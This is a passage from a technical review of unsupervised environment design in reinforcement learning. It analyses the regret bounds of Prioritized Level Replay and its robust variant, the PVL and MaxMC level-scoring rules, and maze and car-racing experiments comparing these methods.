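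The proof supports that result, but the paper prints a different inequality. In the notation used here, it is W(π) ≥ R* − 2H(1 − p), which holds for every policy because R* is by definition the smallest possible worst-case regret. The surrounding sentence describes the policy as "close to having optimal worst-case regret", so the inequality was clearly meant to give an upper bound. The NeurIPS proceedings version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues has the same error.

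The meaning of p also changes between the game and the discussion that follows. In the game, p is the share of levels from the regret-maximizing teacher, and the bound tightens as p rises toward 1. In the discussion, p is the probability of training on a level directly from the generator, and the recommended value is 0. Setting p to 0 in the game would give domain randomization, the opposite of the intended advice.

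The advice itself is sound, because if the student never learns from fresh levels, p = 1 in the game, the second term disappears, and the student's worst-case regret is R*. Jiang and colleagues turned this advice into a variant of PLR that plays fresh levels only to score them.

The corollary provides little information for smaller values of p. If returns range from 0 to 1, regret can never exceed 1, so the bound of R* + 1 at p = 0.5 always holds. In the 2020 paper, half of all episodes in one MiniGrid environment used fresh levels, so the corollary would give no guarantee there even if the curator had ranked levels by their true regret.

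### Corollary 2: two regret-maximizing teachers

If the generator also maximizes regret, the teachers have the same payoff and D is zero. By the first line of the theorem, (π, Λ) is then an exact equilibrium of the base game with a regret-maximizing teacher, so W(π) = R*. The split of training episodes between the two teachers does not affect this result. REPAIRED, where a PAIRED adversary generates the levels, has this guarantee.

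However, the corollary assumes that both teachers receive the true regret, which PAIRED cannot guarantee. The game has no antagonist, whereas PAIRED's adversary receives the gap between its two agents' returns. This gap equals the true regret only if the antagonist plays optimally on each level.

In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues claim that all methods in the framework have minimax-regret guarantees similar to PAIRED's. Domain randomization is a counterexample, since neither of its teachers maximizes regret. At equilibrium, the student gets the highest possible average return on the random levels, but its worst-case regret can be the maximum possible in the environment.

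### A shorter and tighter argument

A bound on worst-case regret doesn't require the merged game at all. The first section's bound for approximate equilibria is enough, applied to all the levels the student trains on. The derivations that follow are not in the paper. Let Λ be the distribution of those levels, whichever teacher chose them, and define

δ = W(π) − Regret(π, Λ)

η = Regret(π, Λ) − minπ′ Regret(π′, Λ).

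The first quantity, δ, is how far the average training level falls short of the student's worst level. The second, η, is how much the student could still improve on its training levels. Let π* be a minimax-regret policy. Then

W(π) = Regret(π, Λ) + δ ≤ Regret(π*, Λ) + η + δ ≤ R* + δ + η.

The inequalities hold because the student could have played π*, whose regret never exceeds R*.

The argument doesn't require any player to be at equilibrium, and the level space can be infinite. The bound applies to any policy at any point in training, but δ and η usually can't be measured, since that requires knowing the best policy or the worst level. The argument also holds for a student restricted to the policies that one neural network can represent, if R* means the smallest worst-case regret within that class.

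*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a counterpart of this bound for finite environments where the agent observes the whole level. It also gives a sharper version for games without an exact equilibrium, which subtracts the minimax gap from the right-hand side. In the earlier example, suppose the student has to commit to A or B while the teacher may mix levels. The student can keep regret to at most 0.100, and the teacher can force at least 0.089, so the gap is about 0.011. The sum δ + η cannot be smaller than this gap. A student trained on the teacher's best mixture chooses B, with η = 0 and δ = 0.011, so further training cannot reduce the sum.

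Random levels enter the bound through δ. With Λ = pΛ₁ + (1 − p)Λ₂,

δ = p [ W(π) − Regret(π, Λ₁) ] + (1 − p) [ W(π) − Regret(π, Λ₂) ].

The first bracket is the curator's error, which is zero if the curator shows only the student's worst levels. Nothing in training pushes the second bracket toward zero. A well-trained student has little regret on most random mazes, so the second bracket will be close to W(π) even when the curator is perfect.

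At an exact equilibrium, η and the curator's error are both zero, and what remains is

W(π) ≤ R* + (1 − p) [ W(π) − Regret(π, Λ₂) ].

There are two ways to simplify this. The bracket can't exceed the range of returns, so W(π) ≤ R* + H(1 − p), which halves the extra term in Corollary 1. Regret is also never negative, so the bracket is at most W(π). This gives W(π) ≤ R* + (1 − p) W(π), and hence

W(π) ≤ R*/p.

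If one policy is optimal on every level, R* is zero, so by the second bound the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is zero for any p above zero, and random levels do no harm. This doesn't follow from Corollary 1. It happens when the agent sees the whole level and can learn the best behavior for each one. Random levels can make the equilibrium worse only if there is a trade-off between levels, as with two mazes that look the same from the start but require different routes.

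Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, and away from it the cost of a small p returns. Keeping η and the curator's error in the calculation gives

W(π) ≤ (R* + η)/p + curator's error.

Suppose R* is 0.089, the student could still improve by 0.02 on its training levels, and the regret on the curator's levels is 0.05 below that on the worst levels. The bound is 0.159 at p = 1 and 0.268 at p = 0.5. Even when R* is zero, the student's possible improvement is still divided by p, so it adds more to the bound when p is smaller.

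### What the student learns from a mixture

If the generator's distribution Λ₂ is fixed, it is possible to say exactly which policy the student has at equilibrium. The student and the curator then play a zero-sum game over

p Regret(π, Λ₁) + (1 − p) Regret(π, Λ₂).

The student minimizes this sum, and the curator can influence only the first term. Against any policy π, the curator can raise Regret(π, Λ₁) as far as W(π). The student's equilibrium policy is therefore one that minimizes

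p W(π) + (1 − p) Regret(π, Λ₂).

This formula, which also goes beyond the paper, gives the objective that an idealized PLR would optimize. The parameter p sets the balance between the worst case and the average over random levels, from only the average at p = 0 to only the worst case at p = 1.

The compromise does not always raise the student's worst-case regret. In the earlier example, random levels are 90% easy, 9% hard and 1% impossible, and policy A has lower average regret on them than B, 0.072 against 0.090. The student still plays the minimax-regret mixture, with A one time in nine, whenever p is above about 2.2%, because the curator offsets the random levels by showing hard ones more often. At p = 0.5, hard levels make up 13.1% of the curator's choices, up from 11.1% without random levels, and the student still meets eight easy levels for every hard one overall. Below 2.2%, even showing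 only hard levels is not enough, so the student always plays A and its worst-case regret rises from 0.089 to 0.8.

### A case where random levels do harm

Jiang and colleagues constructed an environment where the curator can't make up for the random levels. It has four policies and any number of levels, and the payoffs depend on p and a small number ε. The returns below are for p = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and 20 levels, and are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

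| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Each of levels 2–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Policy 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The student has to act without knowing which level it is on. Otherwise it could use policy 0 on level 0 and policy 1 on level 1, and have zero regret on both.

The minimax-regret policy plays policy 0 half the time and policy 1 the other half. Its regret is 0.5 on each of levels 0 and 1, and 0.3 on each of the other 18, where the best available return is 0.3 and it returns 0. No policy can do better in the worst case. Each of the four policies returns at most 1 in total on levels 0 and 1, while the best returns on those two levels add up to 2. The student's regrets on them therefore add up to at least 1, so one of the two must be at least 0.5, and R* = 0.5.

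The equilibrium is different. The student plays policies 2 and 3 half the time each, the curator shows levels 0 and 1 equally often, and the generator draws all 20 levels uniformly. To confirm that this is an equilibrium, take the players in turn:

1. The student's mixture returns 0.3 on every level. Its regret is 0.7 on levels 0 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so the curator can't find a better choice than those two levels.
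2. The generator's payoff is constant, so it can't gain by changing.
3. The student gets more from policies 2 and 3 than from policies 0 and 1, as the next table shows.

| | Average on curator's levels | Average on random levels | Overall average at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.275 |
| Policies 2 and 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The student's worst-case regret is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the minimax-regret policy, but its average regret on the random levels is 0.07, compared with 0.32. At p = 0.5 the worst case and the average have equal weight, so the student benefits from accepting 0.20 more worst-case regret to reduce its average regret by 0.25. No better equilibrium exists, because when the generator draws uniformly, the even mixture of policies 2 and 3 is the only policy that minimizes the weighted sum.

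The curator cannot prevent this. An even mixture of policies 2 and 3 returns 0.3 whatever levels the curator shows. An even mixture of policies 0 and 1 averages at most 0.275, which it reaches when the curator shows only levels 0 and 1.

The paper's calculation gives 0.25 instead of 0.275 because it treats the return of policy 0 on random levels as zero. The difference vanishes as the number of levels grows, but it matters when there are few. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the example works only if there are more than ten levels. Jiang and colleagues state that it can work with as few as three, but this requires a larger ε, between 1/6 and 1/4, and the harm is then smaller, with a worst-case regret below 0.59.

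We can also keep the returns in this 20-level environment fixed and change only p. The last three columns of the table compare the student's actual worst-case regret with the three bounds.

| p | W(π) at equilibrium | R*/p | R* + H(1 − p) | Corollary 1: R* + 2H(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
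| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The student switches to the minimax-regret policy once p exceeds 5/9, so in this environment the random levels stop doing harm well before they disappear from training.

That threshold is specific to these returns. For any p below 1, Jiang and colleagues' recipe gives another environment in which the harm persists, and the student's excess worst-case regret approaches (1 − p)/2 as the number of levels grows. The extra term in Corollary 1 is four times as large. The bound R*/p is much tighter when p is near 1. At p = 0.95, the recipe's worst-case regret approaches 0.525, while R*/p is 0.526. A designer who knows nothing about an environment's trade-offs therefore can't count on a much better guarantee than R*/p while the student still learns from random levels.

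### Levels that include an opponent

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to two-player zero-sum games such as laser tag, where a teacher picks a level and an opponent together. The method keeps a separate buffer of levels for each past opponent and trains the student only on replayed pairs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes these separate buffers. The bounds on worst-case regret apply unchanged if each pair of level and opponent counts as one level.

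Samvelyan and colleagues also state the stronger result that the student's policy at equilibrium is part of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a game in which the opponent knows the level and the student may not. Their proof assumes that an opponent chosen to maximize the student's regret is also playing its best response. That does not follow, because an opponent that blunders can cause high regret when the student fails to fully exploit its mistakes.

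## 2021: robust level replay, which learns only from replayed levels

The theorem implies that the student should not learn from random levels. Jiang and colleagues applied this in robust PLR, written PLR⊥. They kept PLR's random generator, its buffer and its formula for choosing replays, but the student no longer learns from episodes on fresh levels, and the curator ranks levels by estimated regret instead of prediction error.

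### The algorithm step by step

Training begins with an untrained student and an empty buffer. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. A weighted coin decides between a fresh level and a replay. The probability of a replay is the replay rate.
2. If the coin picks a fresh level, the generator draws one at random and the student plays it. The algorithm keeps the episode for scoring but does not update the student.
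3. If the coin picks a replay, the curator draws a level from the buffer, using the mixture of score and staleness from 2020. The student plays the level, and the algorithm updates the student from that episode.
4. In both cases, the algorithm computes a score from the episode. A replayed level gets the new score in place of its old one. A fresh level enters the buffer if it scores high enough, by the same rule as in original PLR.

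The symbol ⊥ comes from the pseudocode, where it marks the blocked update in step 2.

The pseudocode doesn't specify what happens when the coin lands on replay but the buffer is still empty. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024), a software library for UED, starts replaying only once the buffer is half full. It also flips the coin once for a whole batch of levels, which the student plays in parallel. In a typical maze setup, with 32 levels per batch, 256 steps on each and room for 4,000 levels in the buffer, the student would play about half a million steps before its first update, or 0.2% of a run of 250 million steps.

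The next table shows five episodes with invented scores. The buffer has room for three levels and starts with A at 0.40, B at 0.25 and C at 0.10. For simplicity, the example omits staleness, so the level with the lowest score is the one to replace.

| Episode | Coin | Level | New score | Does the student learn? | Buffer afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh | D | 0.30 | No | A 0.40, D 0.30, B 0.25 |
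| 2 | Replay | A | 0.28 | Yes | D 0.30, A 0.28, B 0.25 |
| 3 | Fresh | E | 0.05 | No | D 0.30, A 0.28, B 0.25 |
| 4 | Replay | D | 0.45 | Yes | D 0.45, A 0.28, B 0.25 |
| 5 | Fresh | F | 0.27 | No | D 0.45, A 0.28, F 0.27 |

The student learns from episodes 2 and 4, while under original PLR it would have learned from all five. Level D enters the buffer in episode 1 but has no effect on the student until episode 4, when the student has to play it again because the buffer stores levels, not past episodes. Level E never affects the student.

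### Why less training data can help

Original PLR uses each fresh level both as a candidate for the curator's buffer and as training data for the student. Robust PLR uses fresh levels only as candidates, so training no longer favors accepting higher worst-case regret to do better on average on random levels, as it did in the previous section's counterexample.

In the game, p is now 1, because the curator chooses every level that the student learns from. The replay rate, which is the share of all episodes that are replays, equals this p in original PLR but not in robust PLR. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Jiang and colleagues use the letter p for both.

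| Replay rate | p in original PLR | p in robust PLR | Fresh levels per replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The replay rate in robust PLR therefore determines how often the algorithm searches for new levels, not what mixture the student trains on. A rate of 1 would stop the search. Using that rate after filling the buffer once would make p equal to 1, but the guarantee would cover only the levels in the buffer. Jiang and colleagues tried replay rates of 0.5 and 0.95 for PLR, chose 0.5 for both mazes and car racing, and used the same rate for robust PLR.

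Even with p at 1, the curator chooses some levels by how long ago they were last played, rather than by regret. The staleness coefficient, which sets the share of replays chosen this way, was 0.3 in the mazes and 0.7 in car racing, so staleness decided 70% of the replays in car racing. Those levels had scored well enough to enter the buffer, but they were not necessarily the student's worst levels. They add to the curator's error in the bounds of the previous section.

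### Replacing the prediction error

The guarantee also requires the curator to maximize regret, which the L1 value loss of 2020 doesn't measure. For example, a level might have a patch of ice that keeps even the best policy from reaching the goal more than half the time. A student that already plays this policy has no regret. But its predictions can't be right every time, so the L1 value loss stays high however long it trains, and the curator keeps choosing the level for replay.

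Jiang and colleagues proposed two replacements. Positive value loss (PVL) uses the same sums of prediction errors δₖ but sets the negative ones to zero instead of taking their absolute value:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ).

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the student's predictions with R_max, the highest return it has ever had on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) ).

Suppose an episode has four steps and ends with a reward of 0.5, and γ and λ are both 1. Each inner sum is then the remaining return, 0.5, minus the prediction V. Suppose also that the student once got 0.9 on this level.

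| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction V | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Actual minus predicted return | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| L1 value loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| PVL | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| MaxMC | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

If the best possible return is 0.9 and the student averages 0.5, its regret is 0.4, which is also the MaxMC score. On a first visit, however, R_max would be the 0.5 the student has just earned, so the score would be 0.

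### The bias in each score

PVL compares the student's predictions with what its current policy achieves, so it misses any return that this policy never gets. If a student always takes a long route worth 0.5 and has learned to predict 0.5, its PVL is 0 even if a shortcut would earn 0.9. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* makes the related objection that PVL favors situations in which the student does better than expected, which seems an odd way to look for regret.

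PVL is also closely related to the old score, the L1 value loss. For any number x, max(x, 0) equals half of |x| plus half of x, so PVL is half the L1 value loss plus half the average signed error. If the student's predictions are right on average, the signed error averages out to zero over many episodes, and the two scores rank levels in the same order.

MaxMC doesn't have this problem, because R_max does not depend on the current policy, but R_max may be far from the best possible return. The next table compares the scores on levels that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with γ and λ at 1 and a student that correctly predicts its own success rate. The figures are averages over many episodes. Except in the first row, the MaxMC figures are for levels where the student has already succeeded at least once.

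| Level | Regret | L1 value loss | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Solvable, solved 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, solved 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Icy, where 50% is the best possible | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

MaxMC equals the true regret in the middle three rows, while PVL doesn't distinguish a level that the student almost always fails from one it almost always solves. But MaxMC stays at or slightly below zero until the student first succeeds, and a student that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. On the icy level, MaxMC is calculated as if one lucky success meant the student could always succeed, so it is no better than the L1 value loss.

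MaxMC can also misestimate regret when rewards arrive throughout an episode. Suppose a student drives perfectly and earns 1 at each of four steps, with no discounting. R_max is 4, and the student correctly predicts remaining returns of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the average score is 1.5 even though its regret is zero. In such environments, Jiang and colleagues subtracted only the prediction at the start of the episode, which gives the correct score of 0 in this example.

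Both scores depend on V, which may be wrong. If λ is below 1, PVL partly checks V against V's own later predictions. *PACE* criticizes replay methods because errors in V and the choice of λ can both distort the ranking. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* traces unreliable value-loss scores to unsuitable network architectures and partial observability. Suppose two mazes look the same to the student, which always solves one and never the other, and V predicts 0.5 on both. PVL is then 0.5 for the mastered maze and 0 for the other, while MaxMC gives 0.5 and −0.5. Under either score, the student returns to the maze it has already mastered. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that both scores follow the student's success rate more than its regret.

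Blocking updates on fresh levels may add another error. V usually trains in the same update as the policy, so in robust PLR it learns only from replayed levels. If these are harder than average, V may predict too low a return on an ordinary fresh level. The student's return then exceeds the prediction, and an easy level can enter the buffer with a high score. Replaying the level should correct V, but it uses up training episodes.

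Jiang and colleagues used MaxMC for robust PLR in the mazes and PVL in car racing. Both scores are still in common use. *TABX* (2026), a simulator of battles between teams of agents, offers both for its version of robust PLR.

### What the discarded episodes cost

At a replay rate of 0.5, half of the student's steps lead to no policy update. A comparison with another method can therefore match the number of environment steps or the number of updates, but not both. The table shows the difference for a budget of 246 million steps, which is enough for 30,000 updates if each uses 32 levels and 256 steps per level.

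| | Steps played | Steps the student learns from | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PLR or domain randomization | 246 million | 246 million | 30,000 |
| Robust PLR, matched by steps | 246 million | 123 million | 15,000 |
| Robust PLR, matched by updates | 492 million | 246 million | 30,000 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022) compared methods at equal numbers of updates in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. The paper introduced ACCEL, a variant of robust PLR that also makes small changes to replayed levels and considers adding the edited levels to the buffer. During 20,000 updates in the mazes, robust PLR learned from 164 million steps but played 327 million, while ACCEL played 369 million. ACCEL's higher replay rate of 0.8 meant fewer steps on new levels, but it also had to play every edited level once to score it. Coward and colleagues instead compared methods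 at equal numbers of steps. They also counted the steps of both agents in PAIRED, whereas earlier implementations had counted only the protagonist's.

Whether methods are given equal steps or equal updates can even reverse which one looks slower. With equal steps, Coward and colleagues measured 1.0 hour for robust PLR and 1.5 hours for original PLR, since robust PLR skips many updates. With 30,000 updates each, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) measured 5 hours for robust PLR and 3 for domain randomization in *minimax*, another UED library. Their parallel version of robust PLR, which plays a batch of fresh levels and a batch of replays at the same time, reduced the 5 hours to 3 but did not reduce the number of steps.

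Comparing the methods at equal updates makes sense when simulation is fast and takes little compute, and comparing them at equal steps makes sense when it is slow or takes a lot of compute. If robust PLR wins at equal updates, that may be because of the extra steps it used to search for good levels, whereas at equal steps it has to win with fewer updates. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested for a significant improvement over original PLR in mazes with equal updates, so robust PLR took 500 million steps and original PLR took 250 million. In car racing, they used equal steps, so robust PLR had half as many updates.

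### REPAIRED: a learned generator with two buffers

REPAIRED is robust PLR with PAIRED's adversary in place of the random generator. The protagonist and the antagonist each have their own buffer. The coin flip now also decides who learns:

- On a fresh level, the adversary builds the level and both agents play it. The adversary learns from the gap between their returns, and neither agent learns.
- On a replay, each agent draws a level from its own buffer, plays it and learns from it. The adversary does not learn.

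After either kind of episode, the algorithm scores the level separately for each agent and updates both buffers. The agents need separate buffers because a level that is hard for one may be easy for the other. They therefore usually replay different levels, which leaves the adversary no gap in returns on a shared level to learn from.

In theory, REPAIRED does not need to block updates on fresh levels, because its guarantee holds for any split between the two teachers. The practical reason to block them is that an adversary that is still learning often builds levels with little regret, which the buffers filter out before the students train on them. But the adversary then learns from only some of the episodes. In the mazes, REPAIRED's levels became complex sooner than PAIRED's, but PAIRED's later became more complex. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fast replay explains the early lead and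 that the adversary's less frequent updates explain the later slowdown.

The table gives the average success rate on eight types of test maze after 250 million steps and the average return on 20 copies of Formula One tracks after 5 million steps. Each average is over ten training runs.

| Method | Generator | Curator | Mazes solved | Return on race tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Learned | No | 0.2 | 19 |
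| REPAIRED | Learned | Yes | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomization | Random | No | 0.4 | 341 |
| Robust PLR | Random | Yes | 0.6 | 534 |

Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot, especially in car racing. But with a curator, the random generator did better than the learned one in both environments. The two generators have the same guarantee at equilibrium, so REPAIRED's results are probably weaker because its adversary is hard to train.

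## 2021 to 2026: tests of whether training on fewer levels helps

At an equilibrium of the 2021 game, original PLR's student minimizes a weighted sum of its worst-case regret and its average regret on random levels, while robust PLR's student minimizes worst-case regret alone. Robust PLR should therefore do at least as well in the worst case, and original PLR should do at least as well on average. If original PLR's student had higher average regret, it could lower its weighted sum by copying the other student's policy, which is at least as good in the worst case.

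Few experiments have measured either quantity. Most report success rates or returns on test levels that people designed.

### The maze experiment of 2021

In their main maze experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the generator 25 attempts to place blocks in each maze. An attempt on an occupied tile does nothing, so a typical random maze had about 23 blocks on its 169 free tiles. After 250 million training steps, they tested the agents on eight kinds of maze that were absent from training. Labyrinth is a spiral, Maze requires the agent to back out of dead ends, and in SixteenRooms the goal may be many rooms away. Three others are variants of these. PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor have a new layout each time the agent tries them.

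| Test maze | Domain randomization | PAIRED | REPAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
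| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The paper labels the figures returns, but they are probably success rates, because a return that rounds to 1.0 would require the agent to reach the goal within 12 steps.

At equal steps, robust PLR did better than original PLR on six of the eight mazes, tied on one and did worse on one. But the standard error of each method's mean is about 0.1, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues report as significant, at the 5% level, the larger difference at equal updates, when robust PLR had trained for 500 million steps. About two-thirds of that difference was present at equal steps.

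The choice of settings probably did not favor robust PLR. Jiang and colleagues searched for good settings with original PLR and reused them for the robust version, except for the score, which they chose separately for each. They used three of the eight test mazes (SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze) to make these choices. Without those three, original PLR gets 0.48 and robust PLR gets 0.62 at equal steps, about the same gap as with all eight.

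The curator changed what the student trained on. The random generator's mazes did not become more complex during training, but the shortest paths in the replayed mazes grew steadily longer. Robust PLR's agents learned to solve mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall.

With 50 attempts to place a block instead of 25, the differences largely vanished. After 500 million steps, domain randomization and all the replay methods almost always solved most of the test mazes. They did less well on Maze and PerfectMaze, but still performed similarly to one another. Jiang and colleagues explain that random mazes with this many blocks have enough structure to train a robust agent without curation. They based their main results on 25 blocks because the differences between methods were visible there. The benefit of curation in these mazes therefore depended on the generator typically producing levels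 that were too simple.

### The car-racing experiment of 2021

In the second experiment, the agent steered a simulated car from images. The generator draws each training track as a smooth closed curve through up to 12 control points. The agent earns 1,000 points for driving a full lap, spread evenly over the track, and loses 0.1 points per time step. Jiang and colleagues ran each method ten times for 5 million steps, then tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, with ten attempts per track.

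| Method | Average return over 20 tracks | Average return on the method's worst track |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 341 | 115 |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 7 |
| PLR | 408 | 84 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 |

Robust PLR had a higher average score than original PLR on all 20 tracks, though by only one point on the Dutch track. Its overall lead was significant at the 0.1% level, even though it made only half as many updates (about 1,250 rounds, compared with 2,500).

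Original PLR had a higher overall average than domain randomization but a lower return on its worst track. Robust PLR improved on both. Jiang and colleagues also recorded each method's lowest return in ten attempts at each track, and on many tracks robust PLR had the highest minimum. They read this as evidence for the benefits of minimax regret, but a low return may only mean that a track is hard for every policy.

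### What the 2021 experiments isolate

Original and robust PLR both used the new scores, MaxMC in the mazes and PVL in car racing, so the change from the 2020 score doesn't explain robust PLR's lead.

But robust PLR also makes fewer updates or does more search than original PLR, depending on how one matches the two methods. A test of the mixture alone would have to fix the number of updates and the amount of search, and vary only the share of random levels in each training batch.

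The experiments also can't show that training reached an equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues state that their theory doesn't guarantee this. They didn't measure the student's worst-case regret, and their test levels were outside the range of the training levels. For example, no set of 12 control points can produce a Formula One track, so the minimax-regret guarantee wouldn't cover those tracks even at equilibrium.

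The same experiment included AttentionAgent, an earlier racing agent with a different architecture and far more training, which averaged 477 in a single training run. It did better than robust PLR on ten of the 20 tracks. On Monaco it scored 835 and robust PLR scored 486, so robust PLR's regret on that track was at least about 350 points. On the United States track, however, AttentionAgent averaged −192 and robust PLR averaged 381.

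Selection was also much less strict in car racing than in the mazes. If each stretch of 125 training steps uses one track, the generator produced about 20,000 fresh tracks over the run, for a buffer that held 8,000. In the mazes, there were about 490,000 fresh levels for a buffer that held 4,000. The high staleness coefficient in car racing also spread replays widely over the buffer. The racing student may therefore have benefited mainly from skipping the easier tracks rather than from concentrating on its worst ones. That would be a good reason to use robust PLR, but it has little to do with an equilibrium.

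### The retests

Many later papers compare robust PLR with other methods but not with original PLR. The *minimax* software library, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2023, includes both variants, but its published benchmark covers only the robust one. After 30,000 updates, agents trained with robust PLR solved 82% of test mazes, and those trained with domain randomization solved 55%. With the 2021 code, the figures were 71% for robust PLR and 62% for domain randomization. These results support replay as a whole, but they don't show whether blocking updates on newly sampled levels helped.

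The same is true of ACCEL, which is a variant of robust PLR. However, Rutherford and colleagues use the name "ACCEL" for a version that also trains on random and edited levels, and call the version that does not "robust ACCEL". *Craftax* (2024), which introduced a fast open-ended game as a benchmark, describes both variants of PLR and cites the 2021 paper for the claim that the robust one does better "in some domains".

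In 2024, Coward and colleagues used their library JaxUED to compare the methods directly. They trained every method for 246 million steps, with the same network and the same values for shared settings. The table shows their results next to those from 2021.

| Experiment | Matched by | Domain randomization | Original PLR | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 mazes, 25 blocks | Steps | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
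| 2021 mazes, 25 blocks | Updates | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2021 car racing | Steps | 341 | 408 | 534 |
| JaxUED mazes, up to 60 walls | Steps | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| JaxUED mazes, up to 25 walls | Steps | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

In JaxUED, robust PLR did no better than original PLR, and neither clearly beat domain randomization. With up to 60 walls, original PLR led robust PLR by 0.06, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference over ten runs, which is at most weak evidence that original PLR is better. With up to 25 walls, the two were practically equal. Coward and colleagues call domain randomization's lead in that setting significant, but its lead over original PLR is only about 1.4 standard errors, based on the standard deviations they report.

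Rutherford and colleagues tested both variants in Minigrid mazes and in JaxNav, where simulated robots navigate using laser range readings. For the same number of updates, robust PLR's extra steps increased training time from 42 minutes to 84 in JaxNav with one robot, but only from 29 minutes to 39 in Minigrid.

Their evaluation comes closer than the others to the quantity in the theorem:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
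2. Let the trained agent play each level ten times.
3. Select the α% of levels where the agent succeeds least often.
4. Let it play those levels again and report its success rate.

The replay in step 4 matters because some levels rank among the worst only through bad luck. On a solvable level where only success counts, regret is 1 minus the success rate, so the test with a small α approximates the agent's worst-case regret, at least on levels common enough to appear among 10,000 draws. With α set to 100, the test gives the average over all the solvable random levels, so it covers both halves of the game's prediction.

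The clearest result on the two variants comes from easier Minigrid levels, with at most 30 walls instead of 60. All methods performed very similarly there, except that the robust variants did slightly better on the worst levels. This pattern is expected from the game, but the effect was small, and the robust variants had played more levels. In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates at α = 100, so training without random levels did not lower the average success rate much.

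By 2026, methods that scored levels in different ways were discarding updates on fresh levels. *PACE* computes a trial update on each fresh level, scores the level by how far the update would move the policy's weights, and then discards the update. The student trains only on levels from the buffer. On MiniGrid, PACE's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) was 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest earlier method. However, the paper attributes PACE's advantage to how it scores levels, and the result doesn't show how the same scoring method would perform if the student also learned from fresh levels.

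### Putting random levels back into training

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* states that methods that choose among sampled levels "tend to work best" when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels. Taken as a general rule, this contradicts the 2021 advice. The paper makes the claim in its review of earlier work and does not test it experimentally. Its own method trains only on levels from a buffer, though it includes a term that keeps the choice of levels varied.

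The most direct test comes from Rutherford and colleagues. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), regularly plays thousands of random levels and keeps a buffer of those that the agent solves about half the time. Each training batch combines levels from this buffer with new random ones, in proportions that the designer sets. Changing the proportions affects neither the number of updates nor the amount of search, so it tests the effect of the mixture alone, which the comparisons of original and robust PLR do not.

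In JaxNav, SFL seemed to work better when a larger share of its training levels came from the buffer, and Rutherford and colleagues note the similarity to robust PLR. In Minigrid, an even mixture of buffer levels and random ones was slightly better than the buffer alone. These tests used only three runs per setting. The next table shows the shares experimenters considered and the ones they chose. XLand-Minigrid is a grid world in which the rules and goals vary between tasks.

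| Method and environment | Shares of buffer levels tried | Share chosen |
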